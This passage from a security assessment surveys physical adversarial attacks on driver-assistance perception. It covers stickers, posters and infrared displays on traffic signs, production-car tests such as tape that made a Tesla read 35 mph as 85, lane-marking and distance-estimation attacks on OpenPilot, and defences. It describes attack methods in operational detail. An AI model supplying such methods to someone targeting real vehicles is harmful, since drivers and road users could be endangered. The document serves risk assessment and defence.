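| Graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign | American signs | 66.7% | Not tested |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
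| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The attacks on stop signs were meant to make the American classifier see a speed limit of 45 and the German one a speed limit of 80. With only 15 positions, each photograph accounts for almost seven percentage points of the success rate. Some successes were also narrow. The black and white stickers fooled the American classifier from every position, but in one case it gave the speed limit a confidence of 37% and the stop sign 31%. A system that ignored uncertain answers might have discarded that result, but it would then have missed the stop sign as well.

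The experiment showed that a fixed, printed change to a sign can keep fooling a classifier despite movement, which many people had doubted. It did not show that the attack works on a car, because the attackers knew the classifiers' parameters and cropped each image by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the success rate of the black and white stickers fell to 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, though most of the remaining images still received some other wrong label.

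A car must also detect a sign before it can classify it. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged that another team had failed to fool object detectors with altered signs in 2017, but reported that an improved version of their own attack had fooled one. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), still described such signs as harmless to detectors. More recent results contradict this, at least for appearing attacks.

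### Light, edge patches and disguised signs

Stickers and posters are cheap, but people can see them and the attacker cannot switch them off. According to the comparison by Kühr and colleagues, an attacker with a projector can change the pattern at will and turn it on when a chosen car approaches, but people can still see the light on the sign. Ji and colleagues write that optical attacks are expensive and work only in suitable lighting.

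Infrared light can hide an attack from people, because many camera sensors detect it but human eyes do not. Earlier infrared attacks often needed powerful lasers or produced a pattern that the attacker could not change. Kühr and colleagues instead mounted a small rotating display on the sign. Its infrared lights turn so fast that they blur into a pattern in the camera image, while a person sees a nearly transparent disc. The attacker must be present to install the display but can then switch it on remotely for particular vehicles. The researchers chose the display's position by simulating many placements and counting how often a model misread the sign. This requires the model's outputs but not its parameters. They tested the display on two signs and 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres, and report high success rates.

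The method works only if the camera has no filter that blocks infrared light, so a manufacturer can prevent the attack with a simple component. The camera's exposure must also last long enough to capture the whole pattern, which in practice limits the attack to dawn or night-time. Infrared attacks scored 0.04 on Chakraborty and Chen's scale. Rating both the cost and the stealth of the rotating display as medium would raise the score to about 0.15, still far below the 0.67 of an ordinary patch.

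Most patches cover the sign's number or symbol, where drivers look. Ji and colleagues tried to make patches less noticeable with an edge patch, a narrow ring along the sign's rim that covers less than a tenth of the image on average. They trained a generator to produce rings that fool the model while matching the sign's colours and texture. In digital tests on 265 images, the best success rates against four classifiers ranged from about 80% to 92%.

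For the physical test, the researchers printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of cases on the classifier used to design it and in 43.3% to 51.7% on the other three. The success rate fell with distance. An A4 print seen from 1.5 metres looks about as large as a 60-centimetre sign seen from a little over 4 metres, and a moving car has to read signs from much further away. The researchers also cropped the photographs before classification and did not test the attack on a vehicle. Their results show that an attacker can leave the centre of a sign untouched, but give little evidence of whether the ring would work on a road.

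The physical evidence is stronger for DiffSign, a text-to-image attack by Ma and colleagues. It steers an image generator towards pictures that a detector identifies as a particular sign, and away from features that would reveal the sign to a person, such as the word "STOP". This is possible because people and detectors rely on different features. When the researchers removed the text from generated stop signs, only 19% of the images still looked like stop signs to people, but the detector still detected one in 82%. Removing the shape or the colour affected the detector more.

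The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres, with camera settings matching those in Baidu's Apollo driving system. On average, the detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames. The false 5 km/h limit worked in more than 96% of frames in sunshine, under cloud and at night. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but 47.8% at night. In sunshine and from straight ahead, six other detectors, not used to design the false stop sign, reported it in 64% to 100% of frames.

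Ma and colleagues then drove two production vehicles of different brands past posters that imitated a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign. They made ten runs for each scenario, and the false sign appeared on the vehicle's display in 97% of runs. The attack therefore succeeded at system level against software that the attackers could not inspect. However, the test covered only two vehicles, two types of sign and one sunny afternoon, and the researchers observed the display, not the driving. They tested braking only in simulation, where a false stop sign stopped the vehicle in all ten runs. Three older versions of the attack never stopped it, mainly because the detector recognised the false signs too late.

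The table compares the main methods. The ratings are approximate, because the studies describe costs only in general terms.

| Method | Cost | What people can see | When the attacker must be present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | Low | Marks that can pass for graffiti | While putting them up |
| Poster over the whole sign | Low | A sign with a faint pattern | While putting it up |
| Projected visible light | High | Light on the sign during the attack | Equipment must stay within sight of the sign |
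| Infrared display | Low to medium, but needs some technical skill | A nearly transparent spinning disc | While installing it |
| Edge patch | Low | A slightly altered rim | While putting it up |
| Text-to-image poster | Low | An unusual picture | While putting it up, with no access to a real sign |

### How reliable are the published success rates?

A published success rate is of little use to an assessor if nobody else can reproduce it. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023) of the Joint Research Centre examined this problem by rebuilding GRAPHITE, a published attack on traffic signs. They chose it because it was advanced and well documented, and its code was public. They asked whether a security analyst could reproduce the attack and whether an attacker could apply it outside the laboratory.

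Reproducing the attack took considerable work because the original paper left out some settings and the code contained errors that Hamon and Junklewitz had to fix. Their version reached a success rate of 75.37%, close to the 77.53% they took as the published figure. Both figures are averages over simulated changes in viewing conditions of the same kind used to design the patches. When they tested the patches on a different set of changes, the success rate fell to 54.97%, apparently because the patches were overfitted to the simulation used to design them.

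The researchers then varied the conditions one at a time. The patches succeeded in 70% of cases with no change, in 35% when the image was brighter and in 23% when the perspective changed. When they combined changes in perspective, brightness and colour with small errors in printing and placement, the success rate fell to between 7% and 18%. Averaging over many conditions therefore keeps an attack effective only to the extent that the attacker chose conditions similar to those on the road.

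In a final test, they printed patches on ordinary paper and stuck them on a real European stop sign in a laboratory. Changes in lighting made little difference, but a small change in the camera's angle could determine whether the attack worked. Hamon and Junklewitz concluded that even specialists with limited time could not develop a reliable way to make such patches, and that an attack on a real road would require considerable resources and knowledge. On the attack-potential scale, this would justify more points for time and expertise than a surrogate attack received in the worked example.

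Other researchers have had similar difficulties. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* reports that Eykholt and colleagues' procedure for choosing sticker positions is not publicly available. Ma and colleagues could not fairly test one earlier attack because the paper describing it omitted important settings.

The critique is convincing as a warning about success rates but weaker as an estimate of what attackers can do. It examined a single attack, and its physical test was small and exploratory. A failed reproduction also shows how hard it is to repeat someone else's work, whereas an attacker needs only one method that works. The tools have also improved since then. Ma and colleagues generate an attack in 27 minutes on one powerful graphics processor and plan to publish their code. Their vehicle test also avoids the main objection, because the viewing conditions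 were those of a real road, not a simulation.

Hamon and Junklewitz also suggest that randomly altering a sign might have a similar effect to an optimised attack, in which case attackers would have little reason to optimise. There is little evidence on this. Lengyel, Remeli and Szalay (2021), in *A collection of easily deployable adversarial traffic sign stickers*, designed stickers that they say require no special knowledge or precision to make and attach. They show only a handful of photographs of real signs, in which the designed stickers changed the model's classification and random ones did not. One designed sticker changed the classification from a limit of 30 to one of 120, which simply covering the sign would not do.

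### What makes these attacks harder on a road

All the printed attacks are visible to people. Eykholt and colleagues expected drivers to ignore stickers that look like graffiti, since vandalism on signs is common. Ji and colleagues are less confident, because a patch has to stay in place for a long time and many people will pass it. A picture can also attract attention even when people don't recognize its purpose. In a survey of 121 people by Ma and colleagues, only 21% took the disguised stop signs for real ones, but only 41% thought such images were likely to appear in daily life.

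Repairing a real sign ends an attack on it, but the repair may not happen quickly if people can still read the sign. Inspections help less against appearing attacks, because a road crew checking signs has no reason to examine an advertisement.

Software that looks for suspicious patches has so far offered limited protection. Ma and colleagues tested three such defences. The most effective reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the system then detected only 4% of genuine signs. Another preserved 97% of genuine detections but let the attack succeed in 83% of cases.

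An attacker who wants to target one particular car has to know its route, and until that car arrives, the altered sign affects other cars, whose drivers may notice and report it. A remotely controlled infrared display would reduce this problem, but the attacker would still need to know when the right car was approaching and whether its camera lacked an infrared filter. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker placed on the camera instead. The sticker stays with the car and requires no change to the signs, but the attacker needs physical access to the car, and avoiding that is the main advantage of attacking signs.

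## Do altered signs fool cars that are on sale?

An attacker who designs a sticker using a surrogate model needs it to also work on a production car, whose software outsiders cannot inspect. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether altered signs fool production cars by driving real cars past them. Some signs fooled a car on nearly every pass, but most attacks in the largest test had no effect, even though they had performed well against research models.

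### Early tests on single cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the automotive supplier Harman reported what they believed was the first successful attack on a commercial system using such signs. They knew nothing about the car's software. They trained classifiers on German speed limit signs and computed altered signs that these classifiers misread. At first, they expected fewer than 5% of the altered signs to fool the car.

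To avoid printing hundreds of full-size signs, the researchers displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen and photographed them from various angles at distances of 7 to 15 metres. They kept about 100 signs that fooled a different classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the original sign correctly. They then chose some of these by hand, printed them and put them up around a test track in the Negev desert.

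The researchers drove the car past the signs for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the output of its sign recognition. About 40% of the printed signs fooled it, and did so on almost every lap. This figure applies only to signs that had passed two rounds of selection, and stickers printed without that selection would do much worse. The figure also depends on how the researchers counted. They counted a success if the car reported the wrong limit they had aimed for, or if the recognition system froze for about a minute, which they had not expected. They counted a failure if the car ignored the sign, although that is the aim of a hiding attack.

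McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes an attack that needed much less preparation. Researchers at the computer security company designed stickers using a classifier connected to a webcam and tried them on two 2016 Teslas with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye. The stickers made the system read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers then removed stickers to see when the attack would stop working, and found that a single piece of black tape about 5 centimetres long, which extended the middle bar of the 3, was enough.

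An attacker could fool this camera with tape, without using gradients or a surrogate model to optimise the alteration. According to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*, Mobileye replied that a person could have misread the sign too. The attack failed when McAfee tried it on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, though McAfee describes this testing as very limited. Many of the older cameras were still on the road.

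### Four cars and thirty combinations

Each of these tests covered one make of camera or one car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four borrowed or rented models, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year and from brands that sell well in the United States. The four came from a list of five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. The paper calls them C1 to C4 and, under an agreement with the manufacturers, does not reveal which is which.

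Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks, using stickers on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. They chose the three published attacks that had already transferred from one research model to another in physical tests: SIB, FTE and a version of Robust Physical Perturbations. None of the original teams had published their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and consulted those teams. On research models, the rebuilt versions of Robust Physical Perturbations and FTE worked about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB worked better (84.5% against 60.5%).

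The researchers designed each attack on two surrogate detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, for five functions in total. Three attacks, two surrogates and five functions give 30 combinations, and they tested each one in three drives. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. This means before the car passes a stop sign, but at the moment it passes a speed limit sign, because the cars show a new limit only once they are halfway past the sign.

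| Attack | Surrogate | Transfer rate in the original paper | Stop sign on C2 | The other four functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Physical Perturbations | YOLO v5 | 18.9% | 0 of 3 runs | 0 of 12 runs |
| Robust Physical Perturbations | Faster R-CNN | 18.9% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| SIB | YOLO v5 | 46.1% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
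| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |

Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both worked against C2's stop sign function, but the same car read the altered speed limit signs correctly every time.

The published success rates were a poor guide to which attack would work. Robust Physical Perturbations had the lowest rate but fooled C2 on every run. FTE had the highest rate and had fooled a production car in its own paper, but it failed on all four cars tested here. Each successful attack also failed when the researchers designed it on the other surrogate model. An attacker who can experiment only on research models therefore has little basis for choosing a sticker. Renting the target car would be more useful, because testing took a little over two hours per car and would have shown which stickers worked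 on C2, although the attacker would still have to design the stickers first.

The researchers tested a narrow range of conditions, driving at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons between one and four o'clock. Three runs per combination also cannot rule out an attack that works some of the time. A sticker that fooled a car on 60% of passes would fail three times in a row in about 6% of such tests (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Wang and colleagues consider it unlikely that they missed such variation, because a car has several chances to read the sign on each pass and the outcome never changed between runs.

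They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by the five candidate brands, including the one they did not test, and assumes that all of a brand's models behave like the one tested, so the true share could be much smaller.

The test also leaves out the kind of attack that had worked in 2019 and 2020, in which the car detects a speed limit sign but misreads the number. C2 to C4 resisted attempts to hide a speed limit, but it is unclear whether they would misread a 3 altered with a piece of tape.

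### Cars that remember a sign

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues discovered that some of the cars store signs they have detected. They parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one to three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there, while C1 never did. C2, for example, kept displaying a stop sign until it had passed the spot.

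Ordinary tracking software also keeps objects in memory, but typically for three seconds at most. These three cars keep a sign's type and position in memory until they have driven past it, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. This design makes sense for a driver's display, since a speed limit still applies when a lorry blocks the camera's view of the sign.

Memory affects hiding attacks and appearing attacks in opposite ways. Suppose a car has ten chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and the outcome of each chance is independent of the others. A sticker hides a real sign with a probability of 90% at each chance. If the car remembers what it sees, one detection is enough to defeat the attack, so the sticker has to work all ten times:

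0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The sticker fools the car on about 35% of passes. Now suppose that a poster passes for a sign with a probability of only 10% at each chance. The car has to be fooled just once, and the poster fails only if it fails all ten times:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The poster has only a 10% chance of working at each opportunity, but each pass gives it several opportunities, so the display shows a false sign on about 65% of passes.

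The assumption of independence exaggerates both effects, because consecutive camera images are very similar and a sticker that works in one will probably work in the next. If all ten chances always had the same outcome, the sticker would succeed on 90% of passes and the poster on 10%, as they would without memory. A real car should fall between these extremes.

Wang and colleagues turned the idea into two measures that researchers can calculate without a car. They divide the approach into n stretches and measure, for each stretch i, the share of camera images fᵢ in which the attack works. The distance at which the model can detect an unaltered sign is d, the car's speed is v, and the shortest time in which it can memorise a sign is t. The car travels v × t metres in that time, so it has m = d/(v × t) chances to memorise the sign, or m/n in each stretch. The system-level success rates for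 hiding (SysHA) and appearing (SysAA) are then:

SysHA = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

If a hiding attack and an appearing attack work equally well in every stretch, SysAA is never lower than SysHA. For example, with five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, the hiding attack succeeds on about 3% of passes and the appearing attack on about 97%.

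The researchers applied the measures to printed stop signs filmed outdoors at up to 30 metres. They averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and memorising times from 0.05 to 1 second. The table gives the results for hiding attacks, first on the model used to design each attack and then on six other models.

| Hiding attack | White-box, share of images | White-box, with memory | Transfer, share of images | Transfer, with memory |
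|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Physical Perturbations | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack that works poorly over even one part of the approach will fail against a car that remembers the signs it has detected. At 15 to 20 metres, for instance, FTE hid the sign in only 3.1% of images, even though its designers could inspect the model, so such a car would almost certainly detect the sign there.

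Memory has the opposite effect on the SIB team's false stop sign. The sign worked in fewer images than the team's hiding attack, but once memory is taken into account, it succeeds in 87.6% of cases on the model used to design it and in 64.2% on the others. Memory also makes elaborate appearing attacks less worthwhile. One technique for making false signs work over a wider range of distances raised the share of images in which they worked by 22%, but raised the system-level success rate only from 98.2% to 100%. Because of memory, a defence against false signs has to work throughout the approach, whereas a defence against hiding has to work only once.

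Results from production cars fit this pattern. The false signs that Ma and colleagues tested on two production vehicles worked in 97% of runs, whereas hiding attacks worked in only 6.67% of combinations on C1 to C4. Ma and colleagues accounted for sign memory by moving the vehicle away after each run until the sign had cleared from its memory, so one success could not count twice. However, they used a newer attack on different vehicles, so memory may explain only part of the difference.

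### Is memory the reason the attacks failed?

With memory included, the formula predicts an average success rate of 12.6% for transferred hiding attacks, fairly close to the 6.67% measured on the cars. Wang and colleagues conclude that memory may be a major factor. It cannot be the whole explanation, because C1 has no such memory and still resisted all six attacks on its stop sign function, while C2 has it and was the only car that any attack fooled.

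The pattern of successes does not fit the formula well either. If the outcome of each run were random, some attacks should have worked on one or two of their three runs. Instead, each attack worked either every time or never, which suggests that the outcome depended on whether the sticker suited the car's software. Many of the attacks may have failed because they did not transfer to that software, whether or not it had memory.

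Speed makes the agreement still weaker, because a slower car has more chances to memorise a sign. Suppose a sticker hides a sign in 90% of images from 30 metres onwards, and a car needs half a second to memorise what it sees. At 30 mph the car covers 6.7 metres in half a second and has about 4.5 chances, so the formula gives the sticker a success rate of 62% of passes. At 5 mph the car has about 27 chances, and the rate falls to 6%. The 12.6% is an average for normal road speeds, and the prediction for the car park would be much lower. A hiding attack that failed on the roof might therefore work better in traffic.

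Simulations in *AdROD* (2026), which proposes a defence for object detectors, support the same conclusion. The simulated vehicle was set to brake for a stop sign after detecting it in at least three images within a short time, two of them consecutive. Without the defence, it stopped much less reliably at higher speeds when the sign had adversarial patches.

Wang and colleagues could not determine why C2's stop sign function was so vulnerable. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms. This could explain the result, because it is easier to hide a sign from a system that needs more evidence before reporting one. They could rule out help from digital maps, because no map shows a temporary sign on the roof of a parking structure.

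### From a wrong display to a wrong speed

A misread speed limit does more harm if the car acts on it as well as displaying it. In the McAfee test, the Teslas' Speed Assist feature passed the detected limit to the cruise control, and the driver could set the car to that speed by double-tapping the control lever. After the camera read the taped sign as 85 mph, the car began to accelerate towards 85, and the researchers braked long before it reached that speed.

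The attack therefore worked only when the driver engaged cruise control in that way as the car encountered the altered sign. A driver who noticed the acceleration could also brake. Fortune (2020) quotes one of the researchers, Steve Povolny, who thought it "quite improbable" that anyone would use the attack before cars became truly autonomous.

Fortune also reported that manufacturers were adding map data that shows the correct speed limit. It is unclear how common this has become. Wang and colleagues found 13 major brands that offer sign recognition in the United States. For 12 of these brands, the official websites or manuals they checked mentioned only the camera. Such sources may leave out a map check, so this is weak evidence that the cars don't have one.

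A map check also needs a rule for disagreements, because a car that always used the map's limit would miss temporary limits at roadworks. A car that used the lower of the two values would reject the false 85 mph limit but accept the false 5 km/h limit that Ma and colleagues put on a poster. The 5 km/h limit could be the more dangerous of the two on a motorway, where sudden braking might cause a rear-end collision before the driver could override it.

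In the European Union, Regulation 2019/2144 has required intelligent speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. The system alerts a driver who exceeds the limit, for example through the accelerator pedal, and may take the limit from road signs, map data or both. The driver can override the system or switch it off. If a car does only what the regulation requires, a sign that shows too high a limit would suppress a warning, and one that shows too low a limit would trigger a warning that the driver can ignore. The risk grows if the cruise control also adopts the detected limit without asking the driver.

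### Would a car drive through an altered stop sign?

Altered stop signs matter most for cars that brake for stop signs without the driver. McAfee chose speed limits in 2020 because cars did not yet use stop signs for automatic braking, but some newer systems try to. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) examined what such a system would do. Much of the same team later carried out the car park test.

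The researchers printed full-size stop signs altered with published attacks and filmed them from the driver's side of the road at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. For each of nine distance ranges, they measured how often an object detector found the sign. They then ran a complete driving system, with tracking, planning and control, in a simulator and removed detections to match those rates as it approached the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. They repeated each test ten times from different starting positions.

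The five combinations of attack and detector had an average success rate of about 45% when the detector was tested alone, but none made the simulated car drive over the stop line. The tracking software continued to track the sign through short gaps in detection, and the attacks were too weak at the distances where the car had to start braking. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector still found a sign altered with SIB in 90.4% of images, which left the car enough room to stop.

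The model-level averages also overstate how well the attacks work. Robust Physical Perturbations had the highest average, 71.2%, but more than half of the distance ranges in that average lie beyond 20 metres. The detector missed even an unaltered stop sign at those distances, so any attack there counted as fully successful. In the four ranges below 20 metres, the average for Robust Physical Perturbations was about 35%.

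Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to suit the driving system. Earlier attackers had trained their stickers on all image sizes equally, but a car's camera captures more images of a sign from far away than from close up. As the car drives from 40 metres away to 20, the sign doubles in size in the image, and it doubles again in only 10 more metres. At constant speed, the number of images in which the sign has size s is proportional to 1/s², so the researchers gave small sizes correspondingly more weight. They also concentrated on the distances between where the detector can first detect the sign and where the car can last brake in time.

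Together, the two changes raised the share of runs in which the car failed to stop at the sign by about 70 percentage points on average, while either change alone added only 20 to 28 points. For FTE against YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the share rose from 0% to 100%, although the model-level average rose from 41.0% to 62.3%. A modest improvement in the sticker can therefore do far more harm if the attacker knows where the car has to make its decision.

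The original result of zero also depends on the driving system's settings. When the researchers varied the tracking and braking settings for the same attack at 35 mph, the old version made the car run the sign in up to half of the trials with gentle braking and in none with hard braking. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse outcome with a simpler system. Its simulated car drove at 85 km/h and braked with constant force as soon as it detected a stop sign. It stopped a few metres before an unaltered sign but about 10 metres beyond an altered one, which it detected later. With a braking force that depended on speed and distance, the car stopped in time again. The crude braking rule therefore contributed as much to the failure as the altered sign did.

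Neither simulation included the long-lasting sign memory of C2, C3 and C4. This memory would help the car, since a single early detection might be enough to make it stop. However, the car park test could underestimate the danger of late detection. It counted an attack as failed if the stop sign appeared on the display at any time before the car passed it. That is reasonable at 5 mph, but at 35 mph a car needs about 20 metres to brake, so first detecting the sign at 8 metres is too late.

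Late detection also weakens appearing attacks. SIB's false stop sign has a calculated success rate of 64.2% on unfamiliar models once memory is included. But in the simulation by Ma and colleagues, it was one of the older attacks that the detector recognised too late to stop the vehicle. A false sign can therefore appear on the car's display without affecting how the car drives.

No test described here measured whether an altered stop sign changes how a production car brakes. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), a central reason to test attacks on physical driving platforms is that fooling a detector does not necessarily change how a car drives. On these platforms, each wrong output affects what the camera records next.

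## How exposed are object detection, lane keeping and distance measurement?

Traffic sign recognition is exposed because anyone can reach a sign, the attacker can leave before a car arrives, and usually only the camera can read the sign. Object detection, lane keeping and distance measurement differ on each of these points, and in what the vehicle does with a wrong output. For example, lane keeping steers the car, and object detection can trigger the brakes.

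| Function | What the attacker changes | Must he be present? | What could contradict the error | What the vehicle may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detection of vehicles and pedestrians | A pattern on or near the object, or a projected image | Not once the pattern or projector is in place | Radar, lidar | Fail to brake, or brake for nothing |
| Lane keeping | Marks on the road surface | No | A detailed map | Leave its lane |
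| Camera distance measurement | The rear of the vehicle ahead | Usually, in that vehicle | Radar, lidar | Follow too closely |
| Traffic light recognition | Light entering the camera, or satellite positioning signals | Yes | No other common sensor, since only the camera captures colour | Run a red light, or stop at a green one |
| Lidar detection, attacked by laser | The reflections the lidar receives | Yes | Camera, radar | Fail to brake, or brake for nothing |
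| Lidar detection, attacked with an object or mirror | The shape or reflection of something on or near the road | No | Camera, radar | Fail to brake, or brake for nothing |

### Vehicles and pedestrians

A person or a car is harder to disguise than a sign. A sign is flat and stands still, but a pattern on a coat folds and turns with the wearer, and a camera may see a vehicle from any side. To hide a pedestrian, an attacker also has to get somebody to wear the pattern, which endangers the wearer. The attacker can more easily disguise their own vehicle and leave it on the road.

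Most tests of such patterns cover only the detector. For *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers used a phone inside a car moving at about 7 km/h to film a pedestrian with a patch, who stood still and faced the camera. They then ran research detectors, not the car's own software, on the video. Their patch hid the person for longer than rival patches did. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a camouflage pattern for whole vehicles, tested on a 1:18 scale model car. The pattern fooled three families of detectors in 66% to 73% of cases, less often than in simulation, because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones.

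Even a much higher success rate might not affect the driving, because the tracking software behind the detector bridges short gaps in detection, as it does with stop signs. A 2022 review by Shen, Wang and colleagues, also titled *SoK*, cites an estimate that an attack can succeed on the detector in up to 98% of cases and still fail to disturb the tracker.

Making a car brake for nothing is easier, because the attacker does not have to alter a real person or vehicle. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes posters that look like part of the road surface but make a camera-based detector report an object there. In tests on recorded street scenes, the posters worked best at 9 to 10 metres. Closer up, the camera may not see the whole poster, and further away the poster fills too little of the image. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds, so the false object may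 appear only at the last moment. For the physical test, the researchers had to train a detector for their own camera, because detectors of this kind depend on the camera's properties. A poster designed for one car may therefore fail on another. The researchers did not test the posters on a production car.

Projected images need no such preparation. In a 2020 study, Nassi and colleagues projected pictures of people and traffic signs onto roads and other flat surfaces. They didn't need to know anything about the car's detection model, since almost any detector will classify a picture of a person as a person. Shen and colleagues list the study as one of only three in their review that tested attacks on a real vehicle with an automated system controlling at least part of the driving. The study is better evidence of exposure than the patch experiments, although everyone can see the projection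 and it works only where the surroundings are dark enough.

### Lane keeping

Lane keeping comes closest to sign recognition in exposure. Like signs, lane markings are public, flat and standardised, and an attacker can alter them and leave. However, the attacker has to work in a traffic lane, which is harder than reaching a sign. The sticker attack in the worked example scored 5 points for attack potential. If the assessor rates the window of opportunity as moderate instead of easy, the total rises to 8, which is still well within the band for high feasibility.

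Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise two experiments from 2021. In the first, researchers used printed patches that resembled dirt on the road to attack OpenPilot, Comma.ai's open-source software that steers a car and controls its speed at SAE level 2. In simulation, the patches made the system steer out of its lane, off the road and into collisions. In the second, a car treated a few small white marks on the road as a lane line and drifted towards oncoming traffic. The researchers tested this attack on a real car with automated steering, without knowing the model's parameters.

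A driver at level 2 should correct such an error, but has little time to do so. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is driving at 100 km/h in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, with 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If the system turns the car by 2 degrees, it drifts sideways at almost 1 metre per second and crosses the line in just under a second. A false speed limit usually gives the driver longer to react, so a lane-keeping error has a higher impact at the same feasibility rating.

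A car with a detailed map could notice that the apparent lane leads the wrong way, but it has to know its own position very accurately, and an attacker can target that too. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a laser attack on vehicles that locate themselves by comparing lidar measurements with a map. In experiments on real ground vehicles, the attack caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, with all three popular localisation methods tested. However, this attack needs equipment aimed at the car, so a map still makes it considerably harder to mislead the car with paint alone.

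### Distance to the car ahead

With a single camera, a model has to estimate distance from how the vehicle ahead looks in the image. Adaptive cruise control can use that estimate to keep a safe gap. If the estimate is too large, the car gets closer to the vehicle ahead.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much attacks can change this estimate in OpenPilot's main model. They altered only the part of each image that showed the vehicle ahead in recorded driving videos, and compared the model's estimates before and after. The table gives the average error in metres for different true distances.

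| Change to the image | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 18.34 | 4.25 | 3.92 | 4.65 |
| CAP-Attack, designed for cruise control | 29.62 | 6.73 | 6.42 | 6.83 |
| Auto-PGD, which takes many gradient steps | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |

An error of 34.45 metres makes a car 15 metres ahead appear almost 50 metres away. Chen and colleagues think nearby cars are easier to attack because they fill more of the image, giving the attacker more pixels to change. Random noise has almost no effect, so the errors come from the optimised pattern, not from loss of image quality.

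These figures show how sensitive the model is but give little indication of how exposed it is. The attacker recomputed the pattern for every image, which requires access to the camera's data inside the car. On a road, an attacker would have to put one fixed pattern on the back of a vehicle and drive it in front of the target. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe an attack of this kind, published in 2023, in which researchers disguised the pattern as an advertisement on a truck. The car behind either failed to detect the truck or overestimated its distance. Radar or lidar would reveal either error because both measure distance directly, so cars that rely on cameras alone are the most exposed.

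### What defences restored on OpenPilot

Chen and colleagues also tested several defences. Three process each image before it reaches the model. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, bit-depth reduction rounds the brightness values, and randomisation resizes the image or adds noise at random. In adversarial training, the developer retrains the model on attacked images with the correct answers. A diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, can also redraw each image without the attacker's pattern. The table shows the average error under Auto-PGD, the strongest of the attacks on distance measurement.

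| Defence | Error at 0–20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m | None |
| Median blurring | 25.57 m | 2.20 m | About 20 ms |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.87 m | 0.94 m | About 20 ms |
| Randomisation | 5.04 m | −21.25 m | About 20 ms |
| Adversarial training on four kinds of attack | 5.84 m | 1.47 m | None |
| Diffusion model | 4.98 m | −3.77 m | 1 to 2 s |

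Three defences reduce the error at close range to about 5 metres. The diffusion model is far too slow for driving, because a car at 100 km/h travels 28 to 56 metres while the software repairs one image. Randomisation is fast enough, but it makes a distant car seem more than 20 metres closer than it is, which could cause needless braking. It also produces an error of 4.51 metres at close range when the image contains only harmless noise. Most of the 5-metre error that remains under attack therefore comes from randomisation itself and would be present on every journey.

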